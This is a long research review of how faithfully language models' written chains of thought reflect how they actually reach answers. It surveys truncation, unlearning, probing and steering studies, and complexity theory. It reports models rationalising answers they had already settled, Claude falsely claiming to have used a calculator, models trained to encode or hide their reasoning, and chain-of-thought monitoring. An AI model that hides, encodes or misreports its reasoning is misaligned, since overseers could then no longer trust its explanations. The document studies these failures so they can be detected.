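The averages of neighbouring values are 45%, 60%, 80% and 95%. They fall short of 100% by 55, 40, 20 and 5 percentage points, which average 30, so the AOC is 0.30. For a row of 96, 97, 98, 99, 100, the AOC would be 0.02. A task's score is the average AOC across chain lengths, weighted by how common each length is.

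The score is not the percentage of faithful chains. It can't reach 1 in practice, because a guess sometimes matches the original answer and the model's answer almost always appears in the final sentences.

### Results by task and model size

The large model relied on its chain to very different degrees on different tasks:

| Task | AOC, cutting | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
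|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
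| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. The gain in accuracy from the chain was a poor predictor of how much the model relied on it. On LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet the task had the second-highest AOC. A chain can change many answers and leave accuracy about the same if it corrects roughly as many answers as it makes wrong.

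Planted mistakes produced a higher score than cuts on every task, which makes sense because a mistake adds false information while a cut only removes information. But the model also rewrote the rest of the chain after each mistake, so some answers probably changed by chance.

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes, measuring only how often the answer changed when the model wrote a chain. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six, it did so more often than any other size, including smaller models, which gained little or no accuracy from chains. In a separate test on addition problems, reliance on the chain fell as models grew and as the problems became easier.

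They concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. The models in this experiment are several generations old and had no reasoning training, so the figure of 13 billion is only of historical interest. But the explanation they suggested is still relevant. A large model may be able to answer an easy question confidently without the chain, so the chain has little effect on the answer.

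### An unchanged answer may be one the model already knew

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, questioned whether this measures faithfulness at all. They repeated the size experiment on three families of open models, scoring a model as less faithful the more often it gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. In the Llama 2 family, the larger models again scored as less faithful.

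Some weak models also had high unfaithfulness scores because they favoured one letter whatever the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options and measured how often each model, answering without a chain, still picked the same letter. They then divided the model's score by that share. The weak models now looked much less unfaithful, but the corrected score rose so closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, up from 0.025) that it seemed to measure little else.

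The correction itself produces part of that correlation. A model that always picks A scores 100% / 100% = 1. A strong model might give the same answer with and without a chain 90% of the time. When the options move, it picks the right answer's new letter, so with four options it repeats its old letter only about 25% of the time, and its score is 90% / 25% = 3.6. Knowing the answers therefore raises the corrected score even if the chain has the same influence.

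Bentham and colleagues also raised an objection that doesn't depend on the correction. They hypothesized that a capable model may store in its weights the same information it writes in its chain, and may use that information whether or not it writes it down. Removing the chain then wouldn't change the answer, even though the chain may describe exactly the facts the model used. They proposed testing this by editing the knowledge inside the model.

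### Removing the knowledge as well as the text

If a sentence is deleted from a model's reasoning, the model can still reconstruct it from memory. For their test in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to remove the memory as well.

They split each chain into sentences. For each sentence, they briefly trained the model to make the sentence's content words less probable, changing only one matrix in each of the layers thought to store facts. The altered model then answered the question without a chain. If the answer changed, they counted the sentence as faithful, and they counted a chain as faithful if it had at least one such sentence. The method works only on questions that the original model answers the same way with and without a chain, because otherwise it isn't reasonable to assume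 that both answers come from the same reasoning.

Across four small models and four sets of questions, unlearning the reasoning changed the answer for between 22% and 71% of chains. Planting mistakes in the text changed the answer less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. With Llama-3-8B on ARC Challenge, for example, unlearning changed the answer in 39.6% of cases, while planted mistakes changed it in 16.2%. Testing only with edits to the text would therefore have missed many chains whose content mattered to the answer.

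Tutek and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because a faithful chain can fail the test if the training didn't remove the right knowledge or if the model had another valid route to the answer. But a chain can also pass by accident. Unlearning one sentence changed between 0.5% and 5% of answers to other questions in the same set, and chains had about five sentences, each of which could change the answer by accident. At a typical rate of 3%, about 14% of chains could pass this way if the accidental changes were independent. That is too few to explain most of the results, but it weakens the claim that the figure is a lower bound.

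The test also measures something different from what Lanham and colleagues measured. The altered model never sees a chain, so a change in its answer shows that the written facts match knowledge the model uses without a written chain. It doesn't show that writing them down had any effect. A model could reach its answer first, then accurately write out the facts behind it, and pass. Lanham and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful.

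People's ratings of how well a sentence supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that sentence.

### Are the written steps decorative?

Unlearning requires access to a model's weights, which the makers of most leading commercial models don't release. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a test that only requires sending prompts. They deleted one sentence of the chain at a time and asked the model for its answer again. They also showed the model each sentence alone. They defined necessity as the share of sentences whose deletion changed the answer, and sufficiency as the share that produced the original answer by themselves.

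Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models and called most of the reasoning "decorative". When GPT-5.4 judged whether short reviews were positive or negative, deleting a sentence of its reasoning changed its verdict 0.1% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 on medical questions, it was 1.7%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini seemed very different. On five of six tasks, deleting a sentence changed its answer 74–88% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

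The low figures are probably about right, but "decorative" is a strong word for the written steps. The prompt still contained the review, so a model could read "very, very slow" and judge it again from scratch. Chains also contain redundant steps. If the courier chain calculated 4 × £3 = £12 and then checked that £3 + £3 + £3 + £3 = £12, deleting either calculation would leave the other.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that a model with k independent routes to its answer can have a necessity of at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1%, would need at least 1,000 routes. They reverse the inequality, since their bound implies at most 1,000 routes. With two complete routes, the model could still reach its answer after any one sentence was removed.

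The high figures have a more basic problem. On the reviews, a single sentence from o4-mini's chain led it back to its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would have matched the original about half the time, and the prompt also included the review itself. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program often found no readable answer and counted this as a change. Basu and Chakraborty had already corrected a similar fault, in a program that misread news categories, and the correction lowered Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Unreadable answers raise necessity, so they cast far more doubt on the finding about o4-mini than on the other models' low scores.

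In their most informative experiment, they changed the task to use artificial reviews that mixed praise with complaints, such as bad acting in a beautiful story. For three models whose chains had looked decorative, necessity rose to 28–35%, compared with 3–18% on reviews with a single clue. A sentence seems to matter more when the others don't all support the same answer.

### Which steps depend on which?

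A later step in a chain usually follows from particular earlier ones, but deleting sentences treats the chain as a list. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compare this logical structure with the model's predictions. A language model first draws a graph that links each step to a smallest set of earlier steps that, with the question, justifies it. They then measure how much the model's prediction of each step depends on those supporting steps and on everything else it has written.

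Take the answer a, its supporting steps S, the remaining steps R and the question q. On average over the chains a model might write, the two kinds of dependence are

supported = I(a; S | q)

unsupported = I(a; R | q, S)

where I is mutual information, as before. Unfaithfulness is the unsupported part divided by the total. In the courier chain, the £12 supports the answer of £17. If the remark about rounding still affected the probability of £17 once the model had the £12, that would count as unsupported dependence. Adding up the same quantities for every step gives a score for the whole chain. A separate inefficiency score is the share of all dependence that belongs to steps leading nowhere, such as an abandoned attempt.

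To check the measure, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer, said that an expert agreed with it, and told the model not to mention this. Unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of mathematics problems, but the score for the whole chain did not rise. When they secretly supplied an outline of the solution instead, the whole-chain score rose from 17.7% to 18.9%, and from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that require combining several facts. The scores rose where expected, though most of the changes were small.

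The model also tended to be unsure of answers with high unfaithfulness scores, but neither the unfaithfulness score nor the uncertainty score was consistently related to whether the answer was right. Removing the steps that did not lead to the answer and asking the model again changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

However, q appears in every term, so the measure covers only dependence among the written steps. If a model ignored its chain and answered directly from the question, both quantities would be close to zero and their ratio would mean very little. The measure can show that a chain misrepresents how its steps depend on each other, but it can't rule out that the model answered directly from the question.

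### Testing the measures on models with known faults

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that all these measures are proxies, with no ground truth to check them against. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues addressed this in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) by training models to reason badly in known ways and checking which measures detected the problems. They started with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and used three kinds of puzzle that another small model had solved more than 90% of the time with a chain of thought and less than 20% of the time without one.

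One version, which reasoned post hoc, was given the correct answer in its prompt and learned to write an ordinary-looking solution anyway. An "encoded" version learned to write its steps in a fixed code that replaced numbers and key terms with other words. An "internalised" version learned to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle before giving the right answer, so it had to do any useful reasoning without writing it down.

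The researchers compared p, the probability of the model's answer after its own chain, with p′, its probability after an edit. When the edit removes the chain, the score is

necessity = (ln p − ln p′) / −(ln p + ln p′)

which is near 0 if the chain makes no difference and near 1 if the answer becomes very improbable without it. Two similar scores used a paraphrased chain and a chain from an unrelated task.

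Removing the chain exposed the post-hoc model, paraphrasing it exposed the encoded one, and substituting an unrelated chain exposed the internalised one, so no single edit would have caught all three. The signal from paraphrasing was strongest early in training and sometimes faded later. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues also cite Pfau and colleagues (2024), who trained models to keep their performance with dots in place of a chain. Some models can therefore use dots, even though dots didn't help in 2023.

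The success with post-hoc reasoning came in an easy case. The model's prompt contained the answer even while the researchers were measuring necessity, so the model could do without a chain. A model that has reached a conclusion internally and is now justifying it is a harder case. The formula also exaggerates small differences between high probabilities. If p is 99% and p′ is 90%, necessity is 0.83, although the model is still nearly certain without its chain. The researchers compared each model with its own starting point, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

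*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that validations of this kind are specific to the tasks and constructions used. It also reports that measures of faithfulness based on editing the text and on editing the weights are related but asymmetric, so a good score on one can't replace testing with the other.

### When the answer follows a planted error

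If the answer stays the same after an edit, the model may have had another way to reach it. A changed answer is also ambiguous. If the courier model answers £20 after someone changes £12 to £15, it has clearly used the £15, but it might not have needed the £12 in the original. It might have taken its original answer from the customer's remark, and continued from the £15 only because that was now in the text.

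Tutek and colleagues raise this objection to planted mistakes, and cite experiments in which false statements in the prompt made models abandon answers they otherwise consistently got right. Lanham and colleagues suspected that models without assistant training might follow their own text even more closely, because they are trained only to produce plausible continuations. Models may also stick to a faulty chain even when their activations show signs of the fault. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) studied models' own errors, rather than planted ones, in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They could predict from activations whether a chain was correct, yet the models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains and 4.87 for right ones.

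Planted text can also have too little effect. In *Thought Branches* (2025), sentences the model hadn't written often fitted badly with the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored them or soon overrode them. Having the model generate a different sentence itself changed the later reasoning more reliably. This seems a fairer test of how much the model normally relies on its written steps, because the replacement is something it might have written anyway.

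Reasoning models complicate the test further because they often check their work. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that inserts an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the chain and examines both the steps that follow and the final answer. If the model writes that 3 + 4 is 7 and goes on to the right result, it must have read the error to correct it. Judged by the final answer alone, though, it would seem to have ignored the chain. If the written steps instead carry the error through to the end and the final answer is still right, the answer must have come from somewhere other than those steps.

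## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

Deleting a chain of thought can show that a model didn't need it, but it can't show when the model normally arrives at its answer. The model might have the answer before it writes the chain, or it might work the answer out from scratch once the chain is gone. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the model's activations as it reads the question and writes the chain.

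### Reading and steering activations

In each layer, a model's activations for one token are a list of numbers, often several thousand, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the model represents some property, such as whether a sentence is plausible, the points for plausible sentences may lie in the opposite direction from those for implausible ones.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a direction. Researchers record activations on many questions, label each with the answer the model went on to give, and find a direction that separates the labels. They then test the probe on new questions. A common score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

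A high AUC shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not be using that information. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. If steering towards "yes" changes "no" answers to "yes", the direction can at least affect the answer.

### Predicting the answer before the chain

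In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used both methods on five small models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models were Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. They answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

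The researchers recorded the activations at that last colon, just before the chain. In each layer, they took the average activation for questions the model went on to answer "yes" (μ_yes) and the average for questions it answered "no" (μ_no). The probe direction is the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and w, which measures how closely their directions match. For each kind of question, the researchers used 500 examples to find w and another 500 to test it. They randomised which option was labelled A, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

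The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the gain in accuracy, which is an average:

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gain from chain | Answers flipped by removing the chain | Answers flipped by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
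| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Cox and colleagues argue that the probes did worst on logical deduction because the chain helps most there, so the models must be computing the answer as they write. The figures only partly support this. The chain helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes did much better. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most accuracy from a chain, rising from 65% to 90%, yet its probe was the best among the five models.

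The researchers replaced the chain with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. This flipped at most 20% of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. We would expect such low rates if the answers were already settled, but some are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B got 83% right with a chain and 72% without one, so at least 13% of its correct answers should have depended on the chain. Yet none of the 50 tested flipped. The prompts may explain the discrepancy, because the worked examples included reasoning in the ellipsis test but not in the test of accuracy without a chain.

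A misleading chain can change an answer even when the answer was predictable beforehand. The probes predicted answers about anachronisms almost perfectly, yet misleading chains overturned those answers most often. Before the chain, the models seem to have leaned strongly toward an answer, but contrary reasoning could still override that leaning.

### Pushing the answer the other way

For the steering experiment, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. At every token after the prompt, they changed the activation x in the layer with the best probe to

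x + αw

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. But a hard enough push in any direction could disrupt a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing between "yes" and "no" would change about half its answers. As a baseline, the researchers therefore pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. The flip rate under these random pushes generally levelled off at around 50%. Steering along w flipped more answers in every combination of model and task, and the difference was largest for the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models, which withstood random pushes better.

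The researchers then had another model, GPT-5-mini, classify the chains of thought that ended in wrong answers after steering. They had predicted two types of failure. In confabulation, the model invents a false premise that supports the wrong answer. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the unsteered model stated a true premise and answered correctly. After steering, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the wrong answer. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them. One steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

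In a random sample of 200 classified chains, 108 had both false premises and an answer that didn't follow from them, while 47 showed confabulation and 40 showed non-entailment. Chains with both faults became more common as the steering grew stronger, which suggests that steering was also damaging the models' reasoning in general.

Non-entailment is evidence that steering can change an answer without going through the written steps. Confabulation is more ambiguous. Once the model has written that Messi plays basketball, the wrong answer follows, so the steering may have worked by changing the chain. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, which may simply have made the word "yes" more likely. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer in future experiments. The experiment shows that a direction found before the chain can influence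 the answer, but not that the model normally settles its answer before the chain.

Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Its AUC was above 0.9 for anachronisms, but on the other tasks it was considerably lower than that of the five smaller models. Steering had almost no effect beyond the random baseline, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models compute the answer largely within the chain of thought.

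Two other reasoning models were much easier to steer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call an external tool. A probe applied just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test questions. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and whether the steering was toward or away from calling the tool. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

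The steered chains often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play music. When steered, it gives reasons for setting the volume to 100 and does so.

The difference between the two studies may come from the method. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered while the model was reading the prompt, whereas Cox and colleagues started afterwards. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique, as it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. So the weak effect Cox and colleagues found isn't strong evidence that reasoning models in general compute their answers in the chain of thought.

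### Tracing the steps inside Claude

Probes and steering require researchers to choose in advance what to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular outputs. They trained a more interpretable substitute for parts of the network, made of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others, then checked the map by suppressing or replacing features in the real model.

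When Claude added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Unlike a chain of thought, this explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have influenced the result.

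The researchers also compared chains written before an answer. Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64, as written in its chain. For the cosine of 23,423, which Claude couldn't compute directly, the chain included a false statement that it had used a calculator. Claude had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Suppressing the features for the suggested answer or for dividing by 5 made Claude less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude wrote a chain that led to the new one.

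This chain is a rationalisation, but a test that edits the text could miss that, because if 0.8 were replaced with another number, Claude might well multiply that number by 5.

These cases show that such mismatches occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

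### Early and late answers in long chains

Reasoning models often write for thousands of tokens, so an answer can also form partway through. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. At successive points in each chain, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: applying a probe to the activations so far, making the model answer immediately, and asking another model whether the text had indicated an answer yet. Probes that used a single token's activation did little better than chance, so the researchers used one that combined activations from many tokens.

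On exam questions from MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the text indicated an answer. On the harder science questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern "performative" reasoning. When they asked R1 what "New World Order" meant, the probe was more than 90% confident of the final answer from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

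A confident early answer can still change. On a question about the output of a Python 3 command, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2. After the difference between the versions came up in R1's chain of thought, both the chain and the probe switched to the correct answer. Rechecking is therefore not necessarily for show, even when it confirms the first answer.

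Phrases such as "wait" may also reflect real uncertainty. In R1's reasoning on MMLU, backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of steps in chains where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other chains. But the researchers found no consistent relation between the timing of these steps and shifts in the probe's prediction.

Model size mattered as well as question difficulty. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could generally predict MMLU answers earlier in larger models. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain.

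Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where the answer settles. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence often seemed to settle the answer. They call this jump the commitment boundary. Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached it after only 13–23% of the chain, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

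These figures exclude questions that the model could answer correctly without a chain of thought, where we would expect it to commit to an answer earliest. This exclusion may partly explain why Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than the task, while Boppana and colleagues found large differences between easy and hard questions.

Before the boundary, GPT-OSS-20B often favoured a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped it. Chains with such guesses were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the reasoning before the boundary is meaningful, and call the text after it "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

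To test this, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. The comparison was uneven because in the first case they also removed the rest of the chain, leaving the model no later text in which to correct the damage. When they altered half the numbers after the boundary, 28% of the answers changed, so the text there can still affect the answer, even if the answer rarely changes there without interference.

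Wrong answers can be settled early too. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. In 33.8% of the model's wrong answers, the wrong option was ahead by the middle of the chain and stayed ahead.

The clearest evidence that a model can settle on its answer during the reasoning comes from arithmetic. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where every value is a single digit. Before the chain, even the best probes of the models' activations found the final answer only 18–26% of the time. During the chain, they found it at least 93% of the time. Once the chain was written, changing the activations for the chain could change the answer, but changing those for the question could not. The models had 3 to 34 billion parameters,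 so a small model doesn't always have an answer before it starts writing.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can succeed without detecting a decision. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to speak or stay silent at different points in a conversation. Speaking was the right choice in only about 13% of cases, so a probe that always labeled silence as the right choice would be correct about 87% of the time. Near the end of a chain, the text may already reveal the decision, so a probe can succeed by picking up the words. With controls for these problems, Mendi and Bent found that the decision became readable during the chain when the model reasoned first, and at the prompt in a version trained to decide directly.

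Another possibility is that the probe detects what the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. At the same point, a probe trained to find the final answer succeeded 22.1% of the time, little better than the 18.6% expected by chance.

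A follow-up experiment replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but changed its final answer in only 0.5%. A probe can therefore detect a candidate that the model is only considering.

The same team found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Even before the chain had mentioned any option, a probe could read the final answer more easily than the next option the model would mention. The task, the model and the probe had all changed, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. But the early answers that probes find on MMLU can't all come from detecting the next word. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) avoids the problem by defining commitment as the point when the model's own preference among the possible answers becomes stable, regardless of what a probe can read.

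Even when a probe finds information that the task requires, the model may not be using it in that form. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could detect the digits to carry while Olmo-3-7B added long numbers. Dalton then tried to switch a carry between 0 and 1, which should have changed only one digit of the answer. One method produced the expected answer for 12.5% of 64 test pairs in the fully trained model, and another never did. The model may not add with these representations, or the interventions may have failed to capture how it stores carries.

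Interventions had more effect in an experiment described in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which removed the direction associated with the answer from a model's activations. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 38% of cases for 7-billion-parameter models and up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter one. These are the largest effects across the tasks and layers tested, so typical effects were smaller.

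Most of the causal evidence comes from models of this size or smaller. Boppana and colleagues studied much larger ones but didn't steer them. Their results show that DeepSeek-R1 can often give its final answer to an easy question almost immediately, but not whether it relies on that early answer when it is allowed to finish its chain of thought.

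## When does a model need to write its reasoning down?

A model has little use for a chain of thought when a question is easy enough to answer directly. It can't solve some other problems without one, because of how transformers compute.

### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs another's result generally has to wait for a later layer. The number of layers, or depth, therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it outputs a token.

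Some long calculations fit within this limit. To add a thousand numbers, a model can split them into groups and add up all the groups at the same time. It can't split up repeated squaring this way, because each step needs the result of the one before. For example, if we start with 5 and repeatedly square the number and keep the remainder after dividing by 107, we get 25, 90, 75, 61, 83, 41 and so on.

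Suppose a model has four layers and can do one squaring in each. (A real model has many more layers and would probably need several of them for one squaring.) In a single pass it gets as far as 61, so if the question asks for the 20th number, it can only guess. But if it writes down 61, the next pass can read it from the text and continue from there, with all four layers available again. The model can write 61, 105, 52 and 14, and then correctly answer 81.

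This model never writes 25, 90 or 75. A model can use a chain of thought to do a calculation without writing every step, as long as it can get from each written result to the next in a single pass.

### How much writing adds

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made this argument precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Earlier proofs had shown that a fixed-depth transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class consists of the problems that a circuit of reasonable size can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input, using these gates and MAJORITY gates, which output the value that most of their inputs have.

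Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit for transformers that store every number with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. Without a chain, these can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class that does without MAJORITY gates. But with T written tokens, they can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly speaking, the number of steps the model can take in sequence rises from its depth to T. For an input of n tokens, the results are:

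| Length of the chain | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in AC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Any problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as following five cups through a series of swaps |
| Polynomial in n | Any problem that circuits of polynomial size can solve |

Other researchers have proved similar results under slightly different assumptions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the length of its chain can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The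 proofs typically use the written tokens to record the machine's state and memory, so each pass only has to carry out the machine's next step.

The claim that some problems need a chain rests on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, such as the conjecture that fixed-depth circuits with MAJORITY gates can't solve every problem in P. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit while the depth stays fixed. A model with a hundred layers may solve a short serial problem in one pass, so we can't use the theorems to determine whether a particular model needs a chain for a particular question.

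Li and colleagues tested this prediction by training transformers on four tasks, with and without a chain of thought. One task was modular addition, which can be done in parallel. The other three were repeated squaring, combining a series of permutations, and computing a circuit's output, all of which probably have to be done in sequence. On those three, models with a chain succeeded with only a few layers, while models without one needed far more or failed altogether.

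The pattern in language models is similar but less clear. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps helped only on inherently serial tasks, not on tasks in TC⁰. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the GSM8K word problems with intermediate steps, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone. A limit on sequential steps would explain this drop, but so would the training data, because worked solutions teach a model much more about how to solve a problem than bare answers do.

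### Carrying the computation or decorating it

A model may need the results written in its chain of thought to reach the answer, or it may be able to reach the answer in the same way without them. Most real chains are probably a mixture, since the model may need a few intermediate results but not the restatements, checks and remarks around them.

This distinction helps explain why the chain mattered far more for algebra problems than for school science questions in Lanham and colleagues' tests. Algebra takes several steps that depend on earlier ones, while a science question may only require recalling a fact. Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles also take dependent steps, which fits their finding that the model mostly worked out the answer while writing the chain.

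A chain of thought is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needs the chain, because at least some of the text must have contributed to the answer. But the words may not mean what they appear to mean. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues constructed problems that transformers couldn't solve by answering directly but could learn to solve perfectly after a row of meaningless filler tokens. The transformers needed those tokens, but a reader couldn't learn from them how the problems were solved.

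Filler tokens can't replace every kind of chain, though. Each extra dot lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but the next token is a dot whatever the model has worked out, so no result returns to the bottom layer for another pass. The model's depth therefore still limits the number of sequential steps. To do 20 squarings with four layers, the model has to put the intermediate remainders into the text. It could write them in a code, as one of the models that Liu, Williams-King and colleagues trained did.

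Chains of thought that a model needs to reach its answer also have gaps. Between two written results, the model can silently do anything that takes only a few steps, including choosing which calculation to do. In the courier example, a long tariff might force the model to write out its sums, but it could still decide, without saying so, to round up to match last time's price.

### Hints that take work to use

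The hints usually planted in experiments take hardly any work to use. If the hint is that a professor favours option C, the model only has to pick C. Low rates of acknowledgement in those experiments are therefore weak evidence about hints that a model can't use without a chain of thought.

In an August 2025 study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave models questions they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue, so a correct answer almost certainly meant the model had used the clue. METR then tested whether an automated reader could detect this use from the chain of thought. When the model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for the reader to detect it. METR concluded that automated readers detect complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning.

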